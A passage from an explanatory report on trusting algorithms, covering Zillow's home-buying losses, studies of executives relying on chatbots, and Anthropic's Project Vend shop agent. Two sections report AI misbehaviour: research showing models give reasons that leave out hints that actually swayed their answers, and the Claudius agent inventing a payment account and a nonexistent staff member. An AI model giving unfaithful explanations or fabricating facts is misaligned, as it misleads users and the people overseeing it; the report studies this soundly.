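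| | What they need to know | What they can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | How often the score is right for each kind of customer, which facts it leaves out, and when she may override it | The formula |
| Rejected customer | Which of his data the agency used, how they counted, what would have changed the result, and how to contest it | The formula and the overall error rate |
| Auditor | The formula or the ability to run the model, the data behind it, many people's scores and outcomes, and the explanations that customers received | A short version for lay people |

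The same document will rarely serve all of them. A manager who learns that two more years at an address would have changed one customer's result still doesn't know whether the score is generally accurate. Seeing the formula might not improve her decisions either, and at Tapestry it apparently did not. The customer gains little from hearing that the score is right nine times in ten, because he wants to show that it is wrong in his case.

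The expert's list in the Austrian case would have been more useful to an auditor than to CK. With the formula and a year of other people's scores, a specialist could recalculate her result and check whether the agency treated similar people alike. CK could spot the contradiction in her case because the agency had described her credit as very good. If it had sent her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she probably couldn't have known it was false.

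Zhang's sentence comes closest to serving everyone, since the manager can apply it, the customer can check it against his own purchases and the auditor can compare it with the mailing list. But a rule can be easy to understand and still be unfair. To find out whether a rule as simple as "Refuse anyone who lives in the northern district" discriminates, an auditor needs to know who lives there and how many of them would have paid their bills.

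## Zillow's house-buying programme

The American property website Zillow used price forecasts to buy thousands of homes within months, so it could lose money faster than a lender with an overly generous credit score, whose losses usually build gradually as borrowers default. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the programme, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its jobs. People still disagree about whether the forecasts or the managers were mainly to blame.

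### From publishing estimates to buying homes

Since 2006, Zillow has published the Zestimate, a computer-generated estimate of a home's value. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. A bad estimate may mislead a visitor to the website, but it costs Zillow little. Bad estimates became more costly for the company in 2018, when it started to buy homes, fix them up and resell them (BloombergQuint, *Zillow Wants to Flip Your House*).

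Owners could get a quick cash offer without listing their home. Zillow aimed for a profit of no more than 2% on the resale and expected to earn most of its money from fees and related services (Parker and Putzier, 2021). *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, the Wall Street Journal article that reported this, draws partly on interviews with current and former employees. Zillow Group (2021) said on its November 2021 earnings call that its targets required it to stay within two percentage points of breaking even, and so to forecast prices accurately three to six months ahead.

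This left little room for error. On a $400,000 home, a 2% profit is $8,000, while a 7.26% error is about $29,000. Zillow therefore had more than 100 analysts check the algorithm's prices against sales of comparable homes.

In the first quarter of 2021, profits on home sales were more than twice as high as Zillow had expected. The algorithm had apparently set prices too low. Zillow was also falling behind its purchase target and its main competitor, Opendoor. Parker and Putzier report that managers responded with a plan called Project Ketchup, under which Zillow offered well above the market value estimated by the algorithm and the analysts. The system raised the offers automatically, and one of the increases could be as high as 7%.

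Zillow bought more than 3,800 homes in the second quarter, over twice as many as in the first, and 9,680 in the third. Michigan Public (2021) reports that it sold only 3,032 in the third quarter. In mid-October it stopped making new offers for the rest of the year and blamed a labour shortage. Two weeks later it was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). The next day it announced that it was closing the programme.

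In its results for the third quarter, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million. The later losses were smaller than that, and write-downs for the whole year came to $407.9 million. The division that contained Zillow Offers lost $320.3 million before tax in 2020, when it sold 5,337 homes, and $881.5 million in 2021, when it sold 15,436. That is about $60,000 per home in 2020 and $57,000 in 2021. The programme was therefore losing a lot of money even before the forecasts went wrong, and management was counting on growth to make it profitable.

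### When price growth slows

Zillow lost money on homes while house prices were still rising. On the earnings call, the chief financial officer said that the models had failed to keep up with rapidly rising prices in the first half of 2021. In the second half prices rose much more slowly, and Zillow ended up with homes that it expected to sell for less than they had cost.

Suppose a home would sell for $400,000 today, and the model predicts that its price will rise by 6%, to $424,000, before Zillow resells it. Zillow subtracts $20,000 for repairs and selling costs and $8,000 for profit, and offers $396,000. If the price rises by only 1%, the home sells for $404,000 and Zillow loses $12,000, even though the model may have valued the home perfectly on the day of the offer.

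Buying more homes averages out errors specific to one home, such as a missed damp patch or an unusually good view, but not errors shared by all of them. If the home-specific errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 7%, their average across 10,000 homes has a standard deviation of only 0.07%. But if the model overestimates price growth by five percentage points everywhere, the average error is about 5% however many homes the firm buys.

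Zillow had tested its approach on historical data and in many simulations, but results from one kind of market are weak evidence of how an approach will perform in another. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said on the call that prices had risen and fallen further than the company had modelled as possible.

Barton thought Zillow could fix its forecasts in most markets, and that it could also blame the pandemic, adjust the models and carry on. But he considered it naive to assume such shocks would not recur. The programme would also have to be many times larger to be consistently profitable, and at that size a similar error could put the whole company at risk.

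### Sellers who choose which offers to accept

A company can lose money on every house it buys even if its pricing model is right on average. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, and Zillow offers whatever its model estimates, which is equally likely to be $320,000 or $280,000. The owner knows what her house is worth, so she accepts $320,000 and refuses $280,000. Zillow therefore overpays by $20,000 for every house it buys.

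The model's accuracy across all houses differs from its accuracy on the houses Zillow buys, because owners turn down offers based on low estimates. Economists call this adverse selection. Owners also know things that are hard to capture in data, such as street noise or an awkward layout. In *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), the Stanford economist Amit Seru explains that an offer based on an average house appeals most to people whose houses are worse than average.

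A buyer can protect itself by offering less than its estimate, because some owners will accept less for a quick and certain sale. Suppose the owner in the example would accept $290,000 or more. The table shows three policies for 100 such houses, half with each estimate. The figures exclude repairs, fees and selling costs.

| Zillow's offer | Estimate of $320,000 | Estimate of $280,000 | Houses bought | Average result per house | Total result |
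|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate | $320,000, accepted | $280,000, refused | 50 | −$20,000 | −$1.0 million |
| The estimate minus $30,000 | $290,000, accepted | $250,000, refused | 50 | +$10,000 | +$0.5 million |
| The estimate plus 7% | $342,400, accepted | $299,600, accepted | 100 | −$21,000 | −$2.1 million |

Zillow loses no purchases by making lower offers in this example because there are only two possible estimates, but in practice it would lose some. In the last row, purchases double and the average loss hardly changes, so an add-on like the one reported at Zillow can look like a success even though the total loss more than doubles.

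There is only indirect evidence of how much adverse selection cost Zillow. About 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to the company, so selection could have had a large effect. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022), a business-school teaching case, presents adverse selection as one possible reason for the failure. A commentary in GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, points out that Zillow could test its algorithm on past sales. But an ordinary test of this kind would miss adverse selection, because it includes the houses whose owners would have refused Zillow's offer.

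The selective labels problem was less severe for Zillow than for a bank, because many owners who refused its offer later sold to somebody else, and Zillow collected data on home sales. It could have compared its forecasts with the eventual sale prices of both the homes it bought and the homes whose owners refused. If the forecasts were too high for the first group and too low for the second, Zillow needed to lower its offers even if the average error was zero.

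### Buying before the results arrive

Most managers in the earlier cases could limit the damage from a bad recommendation. Zara's could change a price the following week, for example. Zillow learned what a home would sell for only after it had bought, repaired and listed it, and it kept buying in the meantime. The loss it risks before the first results arrive is roughly

homes bought per month × months until resale × loss per home.

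A company that buys 400 homes a month and loses $20,000 on each would lose $32 million over a four-month delay. At 3,200 homes a month, about Zillow's rate in the third quarter of 2021, it would lose $256 million.

The delay between buying and selling also made Zillow's profits a poor guide for managers to the homes they were buying that summer. The programme looked healthiest in the second quarter, when its average margin was 5.76%, but Zillow must have bought many of the homes it sold then months earlier, before prices had risen so far.

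Fast growth then lengthened the delay. Zillow did not have enough staff to keep up with closings and renovations, and contractors and materials were scarce. Some homes bought in summer would have to be sold in winter, when demand is usually weaker. Zillow also could not stop its losses at once, because most of the further loss it forecast in November came from homes it had already agreed to buy.

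### Bad forecasts or deliberate overpayment

Zillow's managers blamed unpredictable prices. Mind Matters (2021) quotes Barton as admitting that the company had been "unintentionally purchasing homes at higher prices". Industry-wide figures give this account some support. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* (2021) found that the median markup on homes resold by such companies fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third, and that the typical home sold at a loss in several cities. These figures include Zillow's own sales, but a fall that large suggests that its competitors' markups shrank too.

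According to the other account, Zillow overpaid on purpose to reach its purchase target. Parker and Putzier's sources said that the system routinely overrode the analysts' prices with higher ones, and that staff who complained were often ignored or told that the model was working as intended. Court documents in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026) summarise a lawsuit in which shareholders made similar claims. The shareholders also alleged that Zillow had cut contractors' pay, driving many away and contributing to the backlog that it blamed on the labour market.

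These are allegations and anonymous accounts, but it is hard to doubt that Zillow used the add-ons. On appeal, it argued that it had not revealed its use of "manual overlays" until after the period covered by the lawsuit, so it seems to have conceded that it used them. The chief financial officer had also acknowledged on the earnings call that the company decided to speed up its purchases after the first quarter.

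Based on published figures, the add-ons could explain roughly half to two-thirds of the fall in Zillow's margin at most. The average margin went from a profit of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth, a fall of about 11 to 13 percentage points. The estimate assumes that every home sold in the fourth quarter had cost 7% extra and that none of those sold in the second had. Slower price growth and higher costs would have to explain the rest. But without that 7%, Zillow would have roughly broken even in the fourth quarter, while selling fewer homes. The average add-on is not public, so its actual effect may have been much smaller.

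The two accounts are compatible. In spring the algorithm's prices were too low, so managers had a good reason to raise them with an add-on. In effect they overrode the model on every home at once, based on a pattern in its errors. When price growth slowed, the model began to overestimate prices, and the add-on made the error worse. The managers' mistake may have been keeping the add-on too long, rather than introducing it.

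Separating the causes would require the algorithm's price, the analyst's price, the final offer and the resale price for each home. A trial might have made these records public, but in October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the lawsuit (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). It admitted no wrongdoing, and a judge still had to approve the agreement.

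### Opendoor in the same market

Opendoor also used algorithms to buy homes for resale, and it carried on after Zillow stopped. It said its model was designed to respond to changes in prices, including seasonal ones. An analysis by Mike DelPrete, a property-technology specialist, suggests Opendoor may also have been more cautious than Zillow. In Phoenix, the median price Zillow paid rose from $351,000 in May 2021 to $475,000 in September. By then, its competitors had begun to buy fewer homes and pay less for them. Part of that rise may be because Zillow was buying larger homes.

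RealTrends compares Zillow and Opendoor by their markups, the difference between what they paid for a home and what they then asked for it. Opendoor's median markup was higher, and a larger share of its homes had high markups. Seru adds that successful companies kept to standard houses that are easy to value, whereas Zillow entered the market late and also bought unusual ones.

The comparison shows that the market of 2021 did not force every company of this kind to close. It can't show whether Opendoor had a better model, more cautious managers or easier houses, because the companies differed in all these ways at once. Opendoor's survival doesn't prove that its approach worked either, since it made a net loss in the third quarter of 2021 despite record revenue. It also paid $39 million to settle claims that it had misled investors about its pricing algorithm, according to Bloomberg Law's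 *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026). Zillow, meanwhile, had more reason to stop buying houses because it had a profitable advertising business to protect.

### Warning signs outside the model

A Zillow manager who knew nothing about the algorithm could still have seen that something was wrong. The earliest sign was the unexpected profit in spring. Zillow had planned to stay within 2% of breaking even, so a margin of nearly 6% meant that its forecasts were off by much more than the business could tolerate. This error made money, but it was evidence that the next one could lose just as much.

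The jump in purchases was more ambiguous. Sellers might have been accepting more offers because they liked the service, or because Zillow was paying too much. The manager could have compared the final offers with the analysts' estimates of what the same homes were worth. If the offers were consistently higher, and competitors were lowering theirs, overpayment was the more likely explanation.

She also didn't have to wait for the homes to sell, because a listed home's asking price shows roughly what the company hopes to get for it. KeyBanc, an investment bank, examined hundreds of Zillow's listings in October 2021 and found that two-thirds were priced below what Zillow had paid, by an average of 4.5%. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Bank of America checked more than 300 and found large overpayments in some cities. Zillow later argued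 in court that KeyBanc's report had disclosed nothing new. Zillow's own managers could have made the same comparison every week.

Zillow could also have limited its purchases until enough recent ones had sold or at least been listed. For instance, a cap of 1,000 unsold homes would have limited the loss to $20 million if Zillow had overpaid by $20,000 for each. To test the add-on itself, Zillow could have applied it to a random half of its offers, much as some retailers tested their managers' overrides. It could then have compared the number of homes it bought in each half and the difference between their asking prices and their cost.

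## Executives who ask a chatbot

Zillow's pricing model predicted only what a home would sell for, and the company could compare its predictions with thousands of sales. An executive who asks ChatGPT whether to enter the Polish market or drop a supplier usually has no similar record to check the answer against.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Its developer then trains it further to give answers that people find helpful. Zara's markdown tool could only recommend a price, but a chatbot will answer almost anything, and it is equally fluent whether it handles a question well or badly. Developers publish test results, mostly for tasks with known answers, such as exam questions and programming problems. A model that gets 95% of accounting exam questions right may be much worse at predicting whether a customer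 will renew a contract.

A chatbot's answer also depends on how the manager asks. Two executives who describe the same acquisition differently may get different advice, whereas two country managers at Zara who opened the same screen saw the same recommended price. Even the same question can produce different answers, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. An error rate for a chatbot therefore applies only to a particular model, kind of question and way of asking, and nobody has measured one for most of what executives ask.

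### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked about 300 managers and executives to predict the share price of Nvidia, an AI chipmaker whose shares had risen a great deal. Çelebi (2025) describes the procedure in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Participants looked at a chart of the recent share price, and each privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

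The two groups had started with similar expectations. After using ChatGPT, participants raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, such as $142.35 instead of $142, and the discussion group became less likely to. The researchers took the use of decimals as a sign of overconfidence.

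The change in optimism is the strongest of these results, because the researchers assigned people at random and each person's change is a separate observation. The accuracy result is much weaker, because all forecasts of the same share for the same month are judged against one price, so 300 forecasters do not provide 300 independent tests of whether ChatGPT improves forecasts. In the table, both groups start with an invented average forecast of $140 and change it by the amounts in the experiment.

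| Price a month later | Error of the first average forecast | Error after ChatGPT ($145.11) | Error after discussion ($137.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 | $10.00 | $15.11 | $7.80 |
| $142 | $2.00 | $3.11 | $4.20 |
| $150 | $10.00 | $4.89 | $12.20 |

The published result resembles the first row. But if the price had ended more than about $1.46 above the original average forecast, the ChatGPT group's average would have been closer than the discussion group's, and the article's conclusion might have been that chatbots correct executives' excessive caution. Repeating the exercise in other months would help, but only a little if every forecast were still about Nvidia.

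The experiment can't show whether anyone was well calibrated either. If a well-calibrated manager gives 50 ranges that she is 80% sure of, about 40 should contain the true figure. A single range provides almost no evidence of whether 80% was the right level of confidence. The decimals are only a rough measure of confidence, because a participant who copied $142.35 from ChatGPT's answer may have been no more confident than one who rounded it.

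The comparison also doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect, because one group worked alone with ChatGPT and the other talked to people without it. Discussion can improve forecasts even if nobody has special knowledge. If one manager expects a price of $130 and another expects $150, and the price turns out to be $140, each is off by $10 but their average is right. A chatbot that gives everyone the same optimistic argument creates a shared error that averaging can't remove, as happened with Zillow's forecasts of price growth. Parra-Moyano and colleagues sensibly recommend combining AI with discussion among peers, but no group in their experiment did both.

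The version of ChatGPT they used also had no live market data. The chatbots of late 2026 can look up current news, so the result can't show how executives would do with them.

### Ten thousand forecasts instead of one

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o is too optimistic about shares. They picked 100 months at random between 1926 and 2023, and 100 shares in each. For each share, they gave the model up to ten years of monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They withheld the company's name, which the model might have used to recall what happened.

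The model forecast an average return of 2.2% a month. The shares had earned 1.4% a month in the data it was given, and they earned 1.15% in the month it was forecasting. Compounded over a year, 2.2% a month is about 30%, and 1.15% is about 15%. An executive who planned an investment using such forecasts would expect about twice the return she was likely to get.

Chen and colleagues also asked the model for a range that should contain the true return 80% of the time, and its ranges did so in 76.9% of cases. A range made by dropping the highest and lowest tenth of past returns did slightly better, at 79.0%. The model's ranges were still much more realistic than those of finance chiefs in an earlier survey, so an executive might get a better idea of the risk from the chatbot than from her own judgement, even though its central forecast was too high. In a later version of the paper, however,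 Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude that the models' ranges are too narrow.

The model also tended to predict that recent trends would continue. In well over a thousand contests, it ranked ten shares by their predicted performance over the following week, based on the previous 12 weeks. It ranked recent winners higher, as human participants in the same contests had done. But winners tend to fall back over such short periods, so its rankings were on average worse than random ones. This supports one of Parra-Moyano and colleagues' explanations for the Nvidia result, that ChatGPT encouraged managers to assume that a rising trend would continue.

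Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not protect a manager. In the ranking contests, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 73%, but Chen and colleagues found no evidence that using this figure made the forecasts more accurate. Warning the chatbot about the bias may not help much either. Green, one of the researchers, reported in a talk summarised by Princeton (2026) that pointing a model to research on reducing optimism did little to reduce its own.

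Asking a second chatbot may not help much either. When Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude whether the American stock market would rise or fall, the correlation between their answers was 0.78, so the two were clearly not giving independent opinions. Averaging the forecasts of two advisers whose errors are equally large cuts the typical error by 29% if the errors are independent, but by only about 6% if the correlation between them is 0.78. This is only an illustration, because the figure from Chen and colleagues describes the forecasts rather than their errors.

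### Consultants on a task chosen to defeat GPT-4

Share prices are hard for anyone to predict, but in a 2023 experiment, consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) faced a problem that most of them could solve without AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports the experiment. The "frontier" in the title separates tasks that AI does well from those it does badly, and it is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

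On 18 realistic consulting tasks that GPT-4 could handle, consultants who used it finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work than those without it. The researchers also set a business problem designed to make GPT-4 go wrong. Without AI, 84% of consultants solved it, compared with only 60% to 70% of those using AI, according to One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, an account by one of the researchers.

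BCG puts the loss at 23% of the 84%, or about 19 consultants in every 100. Many participants took GPT-4's misleading answer at face value. McGlauflin (2023) reports that GPT-4 users did worse on this problem if they had received half an hour of training on how to write prompts and what ChatGPT can't do. The researchers attributed this to overconfidence. A general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes seems to be of little use to someone who can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

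The experiment shows how much harm a wrong answer can do, but not how often a consultant will get one. The researchers had trouble finding a suitable problem because GPT-4 was more capable than they expected. According to Digital Fluency, the paper did not appear in a journal until March 2026, so the results can seem newer than they are. Models have improved greatly since 2023, and a current one would solve many problems that GPT-4 could not. But a better model can also lead people to check its answers less, as seems to have happened with the recruiters who had the better AI.

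The right amount of reliance also differed sharply between tasks. BCG found that when the consultants used GPT-4 to come up with creative ideas, they did best if they left its output alone. On the business problem, they would have done better to ignore it. A manager who uses a chatbot for both needs what Lee and See call high specificity in her trust. This is difficult because every task looks the same on the screen, so she gets no signal that she should change her behaviour.

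### The same advice in stronger and weaker firms

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI advice helped business owners in their own markets. They studied 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, gave a random selection of them access to a business assistant that ran on GPT-4, and tracked their revenues and profits.

The assistant had no significant effect on average. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial improved by just over 15%, while those that had been doing badly got about 8% worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 3.5%, which is hard to detect among small businesses whose takings vary a lot. Each figure compares firms that had the assistant with similar firms that didn't, so ordinary ups and downs don't explain the gap.

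In a later summary of their results, Otis and colleagues write that neither the questions entrepreneurs asked nor the advice they received explains the gap between stronger and weaker ones. The entrepreneurs differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) instead describes the better entrepreneurs as having asked better questions. It also reports that weaker entrepreneurs tended to adopt generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or advertising more, while stronger ones picked changes that suited their business, such as a better detergent for a car wash or another source of power during blackouts.

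The generic advice could do harm. A café that sells 100 meals a week at 200 shillings each, with ingredients costing 160 a meal, earns 4,000 shillings a week after paying for ingredients. If the owner cuts the price to 180, she earns 20 shillings a meal instead of 40 and has to sell 200 meals to earn the same amount. Lowering prices is reasonable for a café with expensive meals and empty tables, but bad for one whose customers would have come anyway. The owner may know which kind she has, but the assistant lacks that information unless she provides it.

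The weaker consultants at BCG, by contrast, gained the most from GPT-4. On the 18 ordinary tasks, those who started below average improved their scores by 43%, and those above average by 17%. Weaker consultants may have fared better than weaker entrepreneurs because GPT-4 could do much of a consultant's task, whereas an entrepreneur still had to decide which of several plausible ideas to act on. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a chatbot will help weak managers write better strategy papers but won't help them choose a better strategy.

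The Kenyan trial, like the BCG one, used a model that is now old. A newer assistant might ask how many tables are empty before recommending a price cut, which would help owners who didn't think to mention it.

Relying on the chatbot may also affect how well a person does without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found that people who used AI intensively did well on a task even if they hardly engaged with the task themselves. When the researchers took the AI away, those who had combined it with sustained effort did substantially better than the rest. People chose how hard to work, so the more able may have made more effort. Even so, a firm would be unwise to judge a junior manager's progress only by work she does with a chatbot.

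### Reasons written for the reader

In a survey of 2,700 decision-makers for SAS, which sells analytics and AI software, the most common reason for overriding an AI's decision was that the AI had not explained its answer well enough. Respondents cited this more than twice as often as the answer being wrong, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026). A manager who overrides AI for this reason will seldom override a chatbot, because a chatbot can produce a persuasive explanation for almost any answer.

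An explanation is faithful if it describes how the system actually reached its answer. A language model's explanation may not be faithful, because the model has learned from human writing what good reasons for a decision look like and can write them whether or not they played any part. Reasons written after the answer are a post-hoc explanation. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and this text can influence the answer because the model uses what it has already written to generate what comes next. But the text can still leave out the deciding factor.

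Researchers test whether a model's explanation reflects what influenced its answer by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. In a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, a model saw several example questions whose correct answer was always option A. This made it more likely to choose A for the next question, even when A was wrong. In its explanations, the model then argued for A on the merits and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test on models that reason before they answer, adding a hint to the question. When the hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Later models may do better or worse, and the fluency of their reasoning doesn't indicate which.

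A manager can run a simple version of this test. In ten separate conversations, she describes a possible acquisition to the chatbot and says she is keen to go ahead. In ten more, she gives the same description but says she has doubts. She needs several conversations of each kind because a single change in the recommendation could be random variation. Suppose the chatbot recommends the purchase nine times when she is keen and three times when she is doubtful. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference. If the explanations cite only the target's debts and market share in both cases, they omit her own opinion, which strongly influenced the recommendations.

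She can also test a reason the chatbot gives. If it advises against the purchase and cites the target's debts, she can halve the debts in the description and ask again. If the advice stays the same, the debts probably mattered less than the explanation suggested.

A chatbot's reasons can be useful even if they don't reflect how it reached its advice. If it mentions that the target company has lost its three largest customers, the manager can call them, and if the claim is true, she has a good reason to be careful. She should treat the explanation as a list of claims to check. It misleads her if she takes it as evidence that the chatbot weighed the matter properly, because she is then relying on a well-written argument instead of a track record.

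Checking a chatbot's answer takes effort, and people often skip it. Romero (2026), in *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem*, describes three experiments in which 1,372 participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the ball's price. The answer is 5p, but 10p comes to mind first. The researchers secretly controlled whether a chatbot gave the right answer or the tempting one. They call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Participants consulted the chatbot in 54.4% of cases when it was going to be right and 52.8% when it was going to be wrong. They couldn't have known before asking which answer they would get, so the similar rates are unsurprising, though Romero finds them notable. The failure is accepting 10p afterwards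 without a check that would take a few seconds, and few business decisions can be checked so easily.

### How much executives say they trust it

Experiments with executives are rare, so most evidence about their use of chatbots comes from surveys. In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) gives the results by rank.

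| | People surveyed | Trust AI more than their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Executives (vice presidents and above, owners, founders) | 503 | 32.8% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Workers who manage nobody | 2,952 | 16.3% |

Executives and managers both differ from ordinary workers by more than the sampling error, though the gap between executives and managers is well within it. Charter surveyed only people who already use AI, so the share among all executives is probably lower.

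Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the report, suggests that chatbots are better at the summaries and general answers that leaders need than at the specific problems their staff have to solve. If so, executives may be right to trust chatbots more than their staff do. He also thinks that leaders are under pressure to have an answer quickly. In *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, Batchelder (2026) quotes his example of a finance chief who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and quizzes her on the result, even though she knows the context and has spent weeks on the campaign.

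According to Batchelder, 81% of executives say they always or usually check the facts in AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives are 3.3 times as likely as workers to rely on output they doubt. Elliott attributes this to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake, which is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

Russian executives sound much more cautious. CNews' *Топ-менеджеры не готовы доверять ИИ управленческие решения* ("Top managers are not ready to entrust management decisions to AI") reports a survey by Russia's Association of Managers at more than 170 large and medium-sized companies. Only 2% fully trust AI's recommendations, 47% tend to trust them but check them, 39% would rely on AI only for simple, routine tasks, and 12% don't trust it.

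The 2% and the 32.8% are answers to different questions. An executive who thinks that a chatbot is right seven times out of ten, and that she is right six times out of ten, trusts it more than herself, but not fully. She would be among Charter's 32.8% but not the Russian 2%. The surveys also cover different countries and kinds of people, so they can't show that Americans are more trusting than Russians.

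The Russian survey shows more clearly which tasks executives would hand over. 83% would let AI search for and analyse information, and 54% would use it for data analysis and forecasts, but only 27% would have it prepare recommendations for strategic decisions. When asked to name a leader's most important skill in the age of AI, 52% chose setting it tasks and using it effectively, and just 7% chose evaluating its recommendations critically. This is a strange priority, given that nearly half of the executives say they check its conclusions.

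Companies that sell software or training publish many of the other surveys, and their findings tend to suit what they sell. Confluent, which sells software for real-time data, commissioned a poll of 200 British business leaders. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 62% use AI for most of their decisions, 70% second-guess themselves when it disagrees, and 91% would feel more confident in AI that ran on real-time data. In a survey for General Assembly, which sells AI training, leaders used AI mostly for simple tasks, and those with training used it more strategically. General Assembly's *Business Leaders Still Primarily Use AI for Simple Tasks* (2026) reports that 69% use it to search for information but only 27% for scenario planning. The two surveys are hard to reconcile, because leaders who use AI mainly for searches, summaries and emails are unlikely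 to make most of their decisions with it.

Small differences in wording or sample may explain some of these contradictions. *Half of Employees Say They Rely Too Much on AI* (2026), by GoTo, which sells communications software, found that 28% of employees had started to trust AI more than their own judgement. That is well above Charter's 16.3% for workers and not far below its figure for executives.

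None of the surveys can show whether executives trust chatbots too much, because none measured how good the advice was. In the laboratory forecasting experiments, people lost money by trusting themselves over a better model, and an executive who defers to a chatbot may be avoiding that mistake. Most of the executives report checking the chatbot's facts, but this gives them only limited protection. A manager who checked an answer about Nvidia would have confirmed that the share price had risen steeply, but would not have learned whether forecasts based on such a rise tend to come true.

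## Shops run by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as email, a browser or payments. Its mistakes can cost money before anyone sees them, whereas an executive can still ignore a chatbot's bad advice (though some executives trust AI more than their own judgement). Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 50-step task without an error only about 61% of the time.

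Some of the best-documented AI agents run small shops for Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that wants to find out what agents can do and where they fail. Its main business is testing new models for AI developers before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. The company therefore gains from publicity, but it has also published many of its agents' failures.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

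The first shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout, in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent nicknamed Claudius, using the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop for about a month in 2025. Claudius was told to make a profit by stocking popular products and was warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

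Claudius chose the products, set the prices, reordered stock and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. It could search the web, change prices in the checkout system and message customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

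The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it often quoted prices without checking its costs. After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, such cubes became a craze. Claudius bought a lot of them and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, although six cans cost $15 online.

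Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off. If a can costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3, the shop earns 60 cents. With 25% off, the can sells for $2.25 and the shop loses 15 cents. One employee pointed out that Anthropic employees made up 99% of the shop's customers. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

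For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not explain what had triggered this. Anthropic thought the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, and that better instructions and tools would prevent many of the other mistakes.

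### The second phase

Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed most of the set-up, as Anthropic's later report *Project Vend* (2025) describes. They upgraded the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. They also gave it software for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. The agent could now collect a customer's money before placing an order, but it still could not pay suppliers itself, so every purchase went through a person.

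Claudius also had to follow a procedure when a customer asked for a new product, researching the price and delivery time before quoting either. Its prices rose and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

Two more agents joined the business. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise, such as T-shirts and stress balls. Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and ruling on Claudius's requests to give customers better terms.

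The business improved and expanded to New York and London. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's chart shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and consistent weekly profits from October. But branded hats sold at a 50% loss.

### Which changes made the shop profitable

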